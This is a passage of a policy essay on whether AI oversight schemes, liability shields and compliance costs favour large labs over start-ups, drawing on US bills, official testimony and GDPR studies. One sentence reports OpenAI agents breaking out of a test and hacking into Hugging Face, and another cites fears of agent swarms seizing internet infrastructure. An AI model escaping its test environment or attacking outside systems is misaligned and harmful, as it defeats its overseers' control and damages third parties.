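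None of this proves that evaluators turn start-ups away. They have good reason to start with the most capable models, and a small developer with a weaker model would need less of their time. Besides having limited staff, evaluators can inspect only what a developer lets them see. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI's program appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Altman had promised. Mowshowitz calls the four partners credible but concludes that the program falls short of Altman's commitment.

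Still, the arrangements suggest that if a law led many more developers to seek auditors at once, start-ups would compete with Anthropic and OpenAI for the same few experts. Those two companies can pay more and offer more interesting models to study.

The kind of inspection that evaluators now favor would make this worse. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release is not enough, partly because some of the gravest dangers may arise while a company is still using the model internally. Apollo wants evaluators to work inside the developer with the same access as employees. A certifier can reuse software for its next client far more easily than it can reuse months of work by six people at one developer. If each certifier spent $2 million building its tests and $8 million on the work at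 each developer, five certifiers with four clients each would have to charge about $8.5 million per client, and the start-up would decline.

The supply of evaluators could grow. Hadfield and Clark expect that once governments require companies to hire licensed regulators, nonprofit evaluators will either attract much larger donations or become businesses with investors. Software may also take over some of the work. Transluce already offers Docent, a tool for analyzing how AI agents behave, which is closer to the reusable technology the theory depends on. Today's shortage is therefore better evidence about the market's first few years than about a mature market, but a start-up might not survive those years.

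### What the GAO would review

The FRONTIER Act would have Congress watch for a shortage of verifiers. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, would report on the market for IVOs within a year of the bill becoming law and every year after that. Each report would have to cover how many IVOs hold licenses, whether they can meet the demand for assessments, what barriers keep new ones out, and how independent they are of the AI industry.

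These are sensible questions for anyone who hopes competition will lower the price, but the review has gaps. The bill does not specifically require the GAO to report what IVOs charge. It requires recommendations only on their independence, so the GAO could report a serious shortage without having to propose a remedy. The GAO may also have little to describe in its first report, because the Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules before it could approve any IVOs.

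A bigger problem for entrants is that the review is aimed at the largest developers, since only those in the top tier would have to hire an IVO. There are probably fewer than ten such developers, which is close to the situation in which Clark and Hadfield expect competition to fail. A start-up also could not use an official IVO assessment to reassure its customers, because the bill defines an assessment as a review of a very large developer.

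A start-up in the middle tier would instead need an ordinary outside auditor with experience employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety. These auditors would draw on much the same small pool of experts as the IVOs, but the GAO would not have to study whether there were enough auditors or how much they charged.

The bill's deadlines also give the largest companies more leeway if outside reviewers are scarce. These companies would not have to hire an IVO until at least a year after the government first licensed one with room for a client. A middle-tier developer would have to hire an auditor by its deadline even if no auditor had room. Congress could correct this by giving middle-tier developers the same allowance and including their auditors in the GAO's review.

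## The case for oversight without legal protection

Exempting small firms and making audits cheaper would both lower the cost of oversight, but neither would change the legal protection that certified developers get in return. Some critics think this protection helps incumbents more than the oversight does. A rich company has more to lose in court than a start-up with little money, so it gains more from protection against lawsuits. These critics would drop the protection, but they disagree about whether to keep the oversight.

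### Bessent's testimony and Ferguson's remarks

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the House Financial Services Committee on September 15, 2026, that the government should not give AI labs a liability exemption, "which is what they are asking for" (Bracken, 2026, *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). He was answering Representative Juan Vargas, who had asked what the administration was doing about AI safety. Bessent argued that the best guarantee of safety is that companies are liable for what they build. When Vargas pressed him, he warned against "a blank check on liability" and urged both houses of Congress not to consider a waiver.

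Bessent repeated the argument on CNBC the following week. He imagined a lab employee announcing a 10% chance of extinction while the labs asked the government to take over the liability, and called that "good business for them, bad business for the American people" (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). He said the labs could slow down whenever they liked. He also held OpenAI's management responsible when OpenAI agents broke out of a test in July and hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

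Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), spoke at Georgetown University on the day of Bessent's testimony. He said that companies seeking both new regulations and an antitrust exemption were "asking for barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that he was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

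The two officials made similar-sounding objections to different things. Bessent opposed relief from lawsuits. Ferguson thought the regulations themselves would keep newcomers out, and that allowing rivals to cooperate would make this worse. Only Bessent's objection supports the view that the legal protection is at fault.

### What the labs had asked for

Both men spoke days after Dario Amodei called for a slower pace of AI development. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposes three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators employee-like access, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Amodei writes that some of the cooperation between companies is "legally challenging, and will require government support". Bracken quotes Amodei's request for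 "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

That waiver concerns antitrust law. It would let competitors talk to each other, but someone injured by Claude could still sue Anthropic. Gold's (2026) *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* reports that senators had already pursued a similar exemption through the annual defense bill. The confusion may come partly from the vocabulary, since Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the companies as seeking an exemption from "antitrust liability", which is easy to shorten to "liability".

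Anthropic's other proposals don't match Bessent's description either. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* listed mandatory outside testing, government power to block dangerous models, security standards and prompt incident reports. It included no protection from lawsuits, and the legislative framework that Anthropic published alongside it rules out any immunity or presumption. The five principles for legislation in Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) don't include a liability shield. Anthropic had earlier argued that making developers solely responsible for all harm could hinder progress in AI, according to NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), part of the Commerce Department agency's report on AI accountability. That is an argument for sharing responsibility with others, such as the businesses that use a model.

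OpenAI's record fits the charge better. Bracken notes that the company had backed an Illinois bill to limit liability for harms from AI, apparently the one that would shield developers of large models from some claims over critical harms. So Bessent had a real request to complain about, but he attributed it to the wrong proposal and to the labs in general.

The mistake doesn't weaken his argument against relief. Legislators in California and Illinois have both offered developers a shield, whatever Amodei wanted.

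### Why a shield is worth more to a rich company

If a court awards damages greater than a firm's assets, the firm goes bankrupt and its victims never collect the rest. *The Judgment Proof Problem*, a 1986 article by the legal economist Steven Shavell, shows that a firm unable to pay for the worst harm it might cause has too little reason to prevent that harm or insure against it.

Suppose two developers each have a 1% chance of causing $5 billion in harm for which a court would hold them liable. One has $100 billion in assets and the other has $40 million. Certification costs $10 million and gives a developer complete immunity.

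| | $100 billion in assets | $40 million in assets |
|---|---|---|
| Most it could pay | $5 billion | $40 million |
| Average saving from immunity | $50 million | $0.4 million |
| Result of buying a $10 million certificate | Gains $40 million | Loses $9.6 million |
| Result if the certificate were free | Gains $50 million | Gains $0.4 million |

Only the first developer opts in. In general, immunity is worth the probability of the harm multiplied by the smaller of two amounts, the size of the harm and the firm's assets. At these odds, a developer needs $1 billion in assets for the certificate to be worth its cost.

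The last row of the table shows that the large developer would gain 125 times as much as the small one even if certification were free. The $10 million price cited in the fixed-cost argument therefore can't be the only cause of this result. Ordinary liability costs the large developer $49.6 million more, on average, than it costs the small one, and immunity would remove almost all of that advantage for the small firm. This would come at the expense of victims, who could collect nothing from the large developer instead of the full $5 billion.

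Still, a policy that benefits incumbents does not necessarily drive out their rivals. The large developer's $50 million saving is only 0.05% of its assets, while the small developer's $0.4 million saving is 1% of its assets. An extra $50 million would not let a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue cut its prices noticeably. Legal protection would entrench the large developer more if successful lawsuits were common, or if the certificate also helped it win customers.

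The example shows a different weakness in opt-in schemes. Suppose a $2 million precaution would eliminate the risk. The large developer would take it even without an inspector, because it would save $50 million. The small developer would save only $0.4 million, so it would not take the precaution voluntarily. It would also decline certification, so nobody would require it to. The scheme would therefore inspect only the developer that already has a reason to be careful because of the threat of lawsuits. It would also remove that financial reason, so the certifier would have to insist on the precaution.

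Bessent's confidence in liability is only partly justified, for the same reason. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Even the largest developers would be partly judgment-proof in a disaster of that size, since a company with $100 billion in assets could not pay for $300 billion in harm. If that harm had a 1% chance of happening, the company's expected liability would be $1 billion, and the public would bear the other $2 billion in expected harm.

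### What the example leaves out

Some defenders of certification think entrants need relief most, because a start-up has to pay its lawyers even when it wins. The small developer would break even if immunity saved it $9.6 million in legal costs on top of the $0.4 million. That is a lot for a company with $40 million to spend on litigation, but a few serious suits could cost that much.

The example also assumes that the owners can lose only the company's assets. Investors might value a start-up with $40 million in the bank at $2 billion because they expect large profits later. A 1% chance of a judgment that wipes out their stake would cost them $20 million on average, so they would want the company to buy the $10 million certificate. This is probably the most important omission, because the start-ups most likely to challenge an incumbent are the ones investors value highly. The judgment-proof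 argument applies best to small companies that few people expect to become large.

Insurance could change the small developer's decision too. The company would not choose to insure against the full $5 billion. A premium that just covered the average loss would be $50 million a year, more than everything the company owns, and nearly all of the payout would go to people it could not otherwise have paid. But customers might demand some coverage, and if they required $500 million, the premium would be at least $5 million. Immunity would save the company most of that. Together with the savings on legal costs, this could make the certificate affordable.

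The example also simplifies by giving both developers the same 1% risk. This understates the gap, because legal risk tends to grow with the number of customers. If the large developer's risk were 3%, immunity would be worth $150 million to it.

### When customers expect a certificate

In the example, a small developer that declines the certificate faces the same legal risk as before and is otherwise no worse off. That would change if insurers, large customers or government buyers began to expect a certificate.

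Suppose the small developer has $50 million in annual sales, keeps 30 cents of each dollar after the direct cost of serving customers, and would have to pay $10 million for a certificate. If customers who account for $20 million of those sales insist on a certificate, refusing would cost the company $6 million a year, so it would refuse and shrink. If customers who account for $40 million insist, refusing would cost $12 million, so it would pay for the certificate. The company loses $6 million in the first case and $10 million in the second, even though the certificate is legally optional.

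How quickly this happens depends partly on whom the relief protects. The March 2025 version of SB 813 also gave a defense to businesses that used a certified product. A hospital would have had a strong reason to refuse uncertified models, because buying one would have meant giving up that defense. Insurers would have had the same reason to charge the hospital more for using one.

A shield for developers alone might have the opposite effect. A patient who could not sue the developer would sue the hospital instead, so the hospital might prefer a supplier that could still share the damages. It could also ask the certified developer to cover its losses by contract, which would restore some of the risk the legislature had removed. Unlike a rich developer, a start-up with $40 million could not make that promise credibly.

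Government buyers may ask for certificates simply because an official choosing between two models may not be able to judge their safety.

Dropping the relief would therefore reduce the pressure to certify without ending it. Many corporate customers already ask software suppliers for a SOC 2 report, an audit of security controls, although no general law requires one. California has yet to write its criteria for IVOs, so it will be some time before anyone can measure how much customers care about certification for AI.

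If customers do care about oversight, a small developer still has to spend $10 million to meet their requirement, even though it came from the market. But the requirement is easier to defend when it gives a hospital useful information about whether a model is safe than when it gives the hospital immunity at its patients' expense.

### Opponents of relief who disagree about oversight

David Sacks, who dismissed the idea of an AI regulator as "a DMV for AI", wants liability to replace oversight. He responded to the slowdown plan by saying, "Stop pretending you need a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability". Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability*, which quotes him, says it is not taking Sacks's side but agrees that liability is a key issue, because big technology companies have spent 25 years imposing costs on other people without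 paying for them.

Critics of corporate concentration can distrust the largest labs and still want them inspected, and they are often more favorable to regulation than Sacks is. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, called the industry's attempts to regulate itself "a proven failure" and asked Congress to help regulate AI, according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). Ferguson, the current FTC chair, sees the requested regulations as a barrier to entry. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the labs' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" but propose a way to structure talks on AI safety.

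Some legislators are trying to make lawsuits easier. Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). On October 7, Representative Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The same day, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for catastrophic AI risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

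Trahan's position is the clearest example of wanting both audits and lawsuits, which she sees as two ways of holding the same company responsible. The Great American AI Act draft, which she wrote with Representative Obernolte, would back its required audits with civil penalties and court orders, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026).

Even so, her proposals offer developers some relief, because both the draft and the FRONTIER Act would preempt certain state laws. Senate negotiators have considered a similar trade in a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). This kind of preemption doesn't have the bias in the judgment-proof example, because start-ups escape the state rules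 too. Injured people also keep at least some of their claims. The case against relief is therefore strongest when the relief is immunity from those claims.

### Whether anyone would volunteer without relief

Supporters of opt-in schemes can reply that nobody would join one that offered nothing in return. Anton Leicht, an AI policy researcher, argues in The Dispatch's *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet* that a developer chooses private oversight only if it thinks liability is too risky even after taking reasonable care. If the law treated responsible developers reasonably, they would have much less reason to join. Leicht considers this a defect because it gives supporters of private oversight a reason to leave liability law unpredictable.

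Volunteering for oversight without legal protection could hurt a developer. NTIA observes that audits and similar disclosures can help injured people understand what went wrong and bring a case. A developer that invites an auditor may be paying for a list of its own flaws, which a plaintiff can later show to a jury. Some legal protection could be fair compensation for that risk. But NTIA's report also includes a warning from The Future Society, a nonprofit, about "liability-washing", in which companies seek audits to evade liability.

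Anthropic and OpenAI have both accepted embedded evaluators without receiving legal protection in return. But both are famous companies with reputations to protect. A careless developer has less reason to invite evaluators in, even though it needs inspection most.

Critics would make oversight mandatory. Illinois has done this for its largest developers without offering them immunity, which shows that a legislature doesn't always have to grant legal protection to get an audit. Congress may try something similar. Democrats, who take control of both houses in January, are preparing bills that would require independent testing of advanced AI and also address company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). President Trump would still have to sign them, and in September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a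 strong and smart president. Defenders of the bargain can reasonably argue that legal protection might win the industry support needed to pass any law.

Leicht also prefers a mandate because lawsuits come after the harm, and a private certifier has no authority to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. Developers who believe their next model will transform the world may care little about a lawsuit years later. If he is right about their motives, neither the threat of liability nor the offer of immunity would influence them much. He concludes that governments need the expertise and power to step in before harm occurs.

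An audit mandate would bring back the fixed cost for every developer it covered, so critics of relief still need thresholds to protect small firms. But lawsuits do least to deter a small developer with a dangerous model, and a revenue threshold would exempt it from the audit too, leaving it little reason to be careful. Economists often suggest compulsory insurance for judgment-proof firms, which can't pay the damages they might owe. In the earlier example, full coverage would cost the small developer at least $50 million a year, five times the price of the certificate and a much higher barrier than the one critics complain about.

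A better answer might be to require tests of any model that could do catastrophic harm, whoever built it, and to pay for small developers' tests with public money. Taxpayers would then bear the cost of keeping the market open, and injured people would keep their right to sue.

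## How compliance costs compare with the cost of building frontier models

Publicly funding small developers' tests would be cheap if each audit cost $1 million and expensive if it cost $30 million. The argument about entrenchment also depends on the cost of an audit. An audit that adds 1% to the cost of building a frontier model would keep few firms out of the market, while one that adds 50% would keep out most of them. But the official figures both sides might cite are mostly estimates of costs other than audits.

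### What the official figures measure

A fiscal estimate from the California Legislature put the state Justice Department's cost of enforcing SB 53 at about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, for eight staff and outside consultants. The estimate does not include developers' compliance costs.

*How much might AI legislation cost in the US*, from the free-market American Enterprise Institute, collects some official figures on compliance costs. In one case, California officials estimated the cost of the risk assessments that businesses carry out when they process personal information. They used an hourly rate of $56.40, the average of the wages of office staff, compliance officers and lawyers. They then multiplied the cost per business by the number of businesses and got a first-year statewide total of $89 million to $354 million. The rate leaves out engineers,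 who do much of the work of testing a frontier model, so it would be far too low for a frontier audit.

State agencies also estimated what AB 1018, a California bill on automated decisions, would cost them. The State Controller's Office put its own compliance cost at about $3.55 million from 2025 to 2028, according to AEI's *The hidden price tag of California's AI oversight bill*. That would pay for five to seven security staff at first and three or four later. An organization's estimate of its own costs is better than a guess about someone else's, but the Controller's Office does not build AI models, and an agency that hopes for extra funding has a reason to estimate high.

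The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act considered a typical high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, worth about €170,000. It estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 and verification another €3,000 to €7,500, for a total of 5% to 9% of the system's value. The assessment did not cover the duties for general-purpose models, which legislators added later. There is no reason to think that audit costs rise in proportion to computing costs, so the $50 million to $90 million that these percentages would imply for a $1 billion model is not a reliable estimate.

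*New York RAISE Act Compliance Analysis*, a page on Anthropic's Claude website, estimates that complying with the RAISE Act takes 2,100 to 2,800 hours in the first year and 1,200 to 1,600 hours each year after that. These figures deserve no weight, because the site labels the page user-generated and unverified, and the hours come from a reading of the law's requirements, not from any company's accounts.

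It will take time to learn what mandatory audits of frontier developers cost, because Illinois's yearly audits don't begin until 2028. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade groups called the market for AI auditing "virtually non-existent" in a letter quoted in the Assembly committee's analysis of SB 813. They were opposing another auditing bill, so they had a reason to exaggerate, and evaluators such as METR and Apollo do exist. But they were right that auditors lacked common standards, and an audit is hard to price until someone decides what it must include.

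### One-time, yearly and per-model costs

The FRONTIER Act at least shows when the costs would arise. For a developer in its middle tier, the version before the U.S. House of Representatives would require the following:

| When the cost arises | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| Once | Write and publish a safety framework, and set up the internal controls to follow it |
| Every three months | Summarize the catastrophic risks from its internal use of its models |
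| Every year | Hire an auditor, review the framework, renew its registration and pay a fee |
| With each new or substantially modified model | Publish a report that includes the results of its risk assessments |
| After a critical safety incident | Report it to the government |

Only the fee has anything like a formula. The Commerce Department would charge large developers enough to cover the cost of running the register. If the register cost as much as California's $2 million enforcement team and ten developers split the cost equally, each would pay $200,000 a year. The penalty for missing the registration deadline is $10,000 a day, which could add up to more than the fee.

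Official estimates differ on how far costs fall after the first year. In their estimate for personal data, California's officials expected later years to cost 15% to 30% as much as the first. The Controller's Office expected to keep more than half of its initial staff. A frontier developer would probably save even less, since the audit recurs in full every year and each new model needs its own assessment. A start-up with one model would at least pay the per-model costs only once, not four times like a company that released four models a year.

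The added cost of a rule also depends on what a developer already does. Under SB 53, a developer can meet its reporting duty with a system card, which many large developers already publish with a new model, as long as the card covers the required points. The bill does not prescribe a particular standard for these disclosures, according to California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Legislators also dropped an earlier version's requirement for yearly independent audits starting in 2030. So SB 53 probably costs an incumbent with an established safety team very little, but a new developer would have to hire people to do the work.

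Protecting model weights against theft could be the largest expense, and it is the hardest to attribute to a rule because a developer that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model will guard it anyway. Only the extra protection that an auditor or regulator requires is a compliance cost. The FRONTIER Act also counts spending on security and evaluation toward its $1 billion threshold, so a developer just below the threshold could cross it by spending more on either.

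Staff numbers allow a rough estimate of the total cost. A middle-tier developer might need eight compliance staff, as many as California's Justice Department planned for enforcement, at $500,000 each per year. An audit might take two person-years of expert time, as Apollo's work inside OpenAI will, at $1 million per person-year. The developer would then spend $6 million a year before any extra testing or security. The $10 million in the earlier examples is therefore a reasonable order of magnitude, but either assumption could be badly wrong, and the true cost might be $2 million or $30 million.

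### The ratio at the $1 billion line and far below it

Total spending on development is the best single measure of a frontier developer's other costs. It includes salaries, experiments and failed training runs as well as the final training run. The FRONTIER Act's threshold of $1 billion over 36 months is about $333 million a year, and the top tier's $10 billion is about $3.3 billion a year. The table compares three possible compliance costs with those amounts and with a start-up's budget of $15 million a year.

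| Yearly development spending | Compliance at $2 million | At $10 million | At $30 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.3 billion (top-tier line) | 0.06% | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| $333 million (middle-tier line) | 0.6% | 3% | 9% |
| $15 million | 13% | 67% | 200% |

Defenders of oversight rely on the first two rows. A company that can raise $333 million a year can almost certainly raise another $10 million. A serious challenger might also spend far more than the threshold, which would make the percentage smaller. *Certified Safe* projected that a single training run would cost $1 billion by 2027.

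Critics rely on the last row, where Eric Miller's ten-person start-up belongs. No company could survive compliance costs equal to two-thirds of its development budget. But the thresholds in the FRONTIER Act, the main federal bill, would require a developer that small to file some reports at most. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Representative Scott Franklin, who supports the bill, praises it for tying coverage to large investments in AI research and development. The last row therefore describes a scheme without thresholds, or one in which customers refuse to buy uncertified models, rather than the FRONTIER Act.

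The compliance cost in the second row looks worse as a share of revenue. A developer just over both of the middle tier's thresholds has sales of about $17 million a year, so a $10 million compliance bill would equal about 60% of its revenue.

Both percentages are correct, and which one matters depends on who is paying. This developer spends $20 on AI for every dollar it earns, so it relies on its investors, and compliance adds 3% to what they must put in. That is not much of a barrier while they expect large profits later. If they stop funding the company and it has to cover its costs from sales, the 60% becomes the relevant figure. The developer could then train smaller models to spend less on computing, but it could not buy a smaller audit. It might also remain in the middle tier for a couple of years after cutting back, because the bill's tiers depend on spending over the previous 36 months.

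The cost of compliance alone is therefore unlikely to keep a well-funded challenger out of the frontier market. It is a greater threat to a developer that is running out of money. An unusually expensive audit would be a real burden even at the $1 billion threshold, and nobody can yet rule one out.

### What a 30-day wait could cost

Audit fees do not include the cost of waiting to release a model. The clearest American example of such a delay is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. The order shows how a review before release can affect a company's schedule, although it is not an oversight-for-relief bargain because it gives developers no protection from lawsuits or state rules.

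In *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), Trump gave several departments 60 days to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified benchmarking process. Developers can then give the government access to a qualifying model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", which the government helps to select.

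The 30 days come before the release to partners, though people often describe this as a 30-day review before public release. The order sets no limit on how long the partners have the model to themselves, so the public launch could come much later.

A draft from May would have given the government up to 90 days for the review, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). A developer at the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion threshold spends about $900,000 a day. If it could not launch its new model until the review ended, it would spend about $13 million over 14 days, $27 million over 30 days or $82 million over 90. The 30-day figure is nearly three times the $10 million cost of the certificate.

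That overstates the loss, because the developer's researchers could start on the next model or finish their own safety tests in the meantime. A developer that knows about the review in advance can also plan around it, and Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises companies to consider doing so. If the government's month-long review overlaps with a month of testing that the developer would have done anyway, the review may not delay the launch.

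A delay can easily cost an incumbent more in dollars than a newcomer. If a new model would raise Anthropic's annualized revenue of $65 billion by 5%, launching it a month late would postpone about $270 million in sales. But Anthropic would still collect more than $5 billion that month from its existing products.

A start-up with one product has no such income. Suppose it has enough cash for four months and plans to launch in one, leaving three months of sales to show investors before the money runs out. If a review delayed the launch by 30 days, it would have only two, and would have to negotiate with investors who knew it was nearly broke. It might have to sell them a much larger share of the company or accept an offer from one of the incumbents. The start-up suffers more than Anthropic even though both wait equally long, and the unequal queues that *Certified Safe* describes would add to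 this disadvantage.

The wait also uses up part of a new model's commercial life. Open models lag behind closed ones by about four months, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Mozilla campaigns for open technology, but its estimate agrees with one from Epoch AI. A closed model that waits 30 days could therefore lose a quarter of the period in which customers cannot get something similar for free. When that period ends, an incumbent still has its brand and existing contracts, but a start-up may need those months to win its first customers. The White House exempts American open models from the wait, which makes this worse for a closed start-up competing with them.

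A mandatory review would be harder to plan for. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would require developers to give the NSA access to a covered model, including its weights and the software needed to run it, at least 21 days before release. The bill covers models by their capabilities instead of their training compute, so a small developer with an unusually efficient model could fall under it. After a seven-day warning, the fine for withholding access would be at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed on the market. A fine of at least $3 million a month would be trivial for Anthropic, but it would be nearly three-quarters of the monthly sales of a developer at the FRONTIER Act's $50 million revenue threshold.

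Still, the government could not use Warner's bill to stop a release. The law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) notes that a developer would not need approval or have to fix the problems that testing found. The bill does not make release depend on the NSA finishing its tests, but it does not specify what happens if the 21 days run out first. A large developer could pay lawyers to work out whether it was safe to go ahead, while a smaller one might wait.

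Some kinds of oversight do not cause delay. The FRONTIER Act's yearly audit examines the developer as a whole, so a new model could go on sale between audits. The developer would only have to publish its report by the day of release. Under the March 2025 version of SB 813, a developer waiting for its certificate could also have launched, but without the legal defense it was paying for. An incumbent could have accepted the risk of a few weeks without that defense more easily than a start-up with little money for lawyers.

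### A standard that developers cannot read

A start-up can budget for a 30-day wait if it knows the wait will last 30 days and what its model must do to pass. The federal framework offered neither assurance. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House completed the framework by its August 1 deadline but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

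Adam Conner, vice president for technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues in the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (August 2026) that the government has in practice started to license frontier models. He relies on what happened after Trump signed the order, which expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing. On June 12, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public use. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch.

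Conner reasons that OpenAI could hardly treat the request as optional after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. He later wrote in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that as of October the public still did not know which models the framework covered or who had access to it (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*).

GPT-5.6 spent only 12 days in limited release, far fewer than the 30 in the order, but OpenAI could not have known that when it agreed. A start-up in that position would have to keep enough cash for the longest wait it could reasonably expect. If that were 90 days, it would need to hold the $82 million calculated earlier, even if approval took less than two weeks. So the uncertainty has a cost even when the government acts quickly, because the start-up has to raise money it may never spend.

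The law firm Paul Weiss warned that the framework's benchmarks might never become public because they would be classified. A developer could then find out whether the framework covered its model only by approaching the government, as hightechir points out in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. Saif Khan, a former technology adviser in the Biden administration, called the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS.

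Large developers can cope with this better because they deal with officials often enough to learn informally what will satisfy them, and they can hire former officials with security clearances. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI all signed a White House commitment on independent audits in September after a roundtable with Trump. A start-up that did not attend would have to guess what officials wanted. If it guessed wrong, it might have to retrain its only model or add safeguards at the last minute, while still paying its staff.

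Just Security, a publication on law and national security, argued that courts would quickly block any permit system that had no basis in a statute, which is a good legal objection to the word "licensing". That might not help a start-up, which could run out of cash before a lawsuit ends. The objection also does not cover export controls, for which the government used existing powers instead of creating a permit.

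The evidence so far does not show that the system favors incumbents. Anthropic and OpenAI, the only developers known to have had releases restricted, are among the largest, and smaller rivals presumably gained some customers while Mythos and Fable were unavailable. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* raised the suspicion that the government was punishing Anthropic over an earlier dispute about military uses of Claude. Conner similarly worries that a president could hold back one company's model while letting a competitor release its own. Officials with that much discretion can help whichever company they prefer, so a well-connected start-up might do better than an incumbent out of favor.

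Size still affects how well a company withstands losing the government's favor. Anthropic lost access to its newest products for a time and later released others. A developer with a single model and four months of cash might not have survived until the government reversed its decision.

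## What compliance rules did to competition in other industries

AI oversight is too new for anyone to have measured its effect on competition, but economists have studied similar rules elsewhere, especially the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). This European Union privacy law took effect on May 25, 2018. It covers any firm that handles EU residents' personal data, and regulators can fine violators up to 4% of their worldwide revenue. Firms get no legal protection in return, so studies of the GDPR can test the critics' claim about compliance but not the one about relief.

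### Why websites kept Google and dropped its rivals

Websites hire outside vendors to sell advertising, host videos and count visitors. Under the GDPR, each vendor that receives visitors' data adds to the website's legal risk. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked the vendors that more than 27,000 leading websites used during 2018. They visited each site through a connection that made them look like French users and recorded which vendors' servers the browser contacted.

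A week after the law took effect, the average website had cut its vendors by about 15%, from 14.5 to 12.5, and the vendor market was 17% more concentrated. The economists measured concentration by adding up the squares of the vendors' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 on this index, and ten firms of equal size score 1,000. The vendor market's score rose from 146 to 171, which is still very low. The index may make the market look more competitive than it is, because websites often use several advertising vendors at once. Google's main advertising platform reached 78% of sites but counted as only 14.5% of its category.

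An earlier version, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg's *Privacy & market concentration* (2022), shows that Google and Facebook benefited. When a site that used both Google's platform and another advertising vendor dropped one of them, it kept Google 98.9% of the time. In the same choice between social media vendors, sites kept Facebook 87% of the time. Concentration among the remaining companies fell by 6%.

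The fixed-cost argument cannot explain this, because about three quarters of the cuts came within two days of the deadline, too quickly for compliance bills to have bankrupted the small vendors. Instead, their customers left. Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites may have expected large vendors to offer a better product or to keep them out of legal trouble. AI start-ups could lose customers the same way if a hospital feared being sued over an unfamiliar model. Websites in 2018 had no official certificate to distinguish careful small vendors from careless ones, so defenders of certification can fairly claim that one might have helped.

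The effect also faded. By the end of 2018, vendor numbers and concentration had returned to their earlier levels, except in advertising, which was still 6% more concentrated. But regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020, and website owners may have become less careful once they noticed, so a strictly enforced rule might have had a more lasting effect. The researchers also had no clean group of unaffected websites for comparison, so they trust their estimates for the first week more than the later ones. *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, by Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues, followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found that concentration rose.

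Only a handful of companies build frontier AI models, while the study counted 165 advertising vendors. A website can also drop one of its many vendors overnight, whereas DoorDash estimated that replacing a single AI model could take six months. Customers would therefore probably leave small AI developers more slowly, but they might be just as slow to come back.

### Fewer venture deals and fewer apps

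Investors can pull back from small firms too. The economists Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture capital deals in Europe and the United States from January 2014 to April 2019. After the GDPR, European ventures received 26.1% fewer deals a month relative to American ones, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021). The drop was about 30% for companies up to three years old and 34% for early-stage deals.

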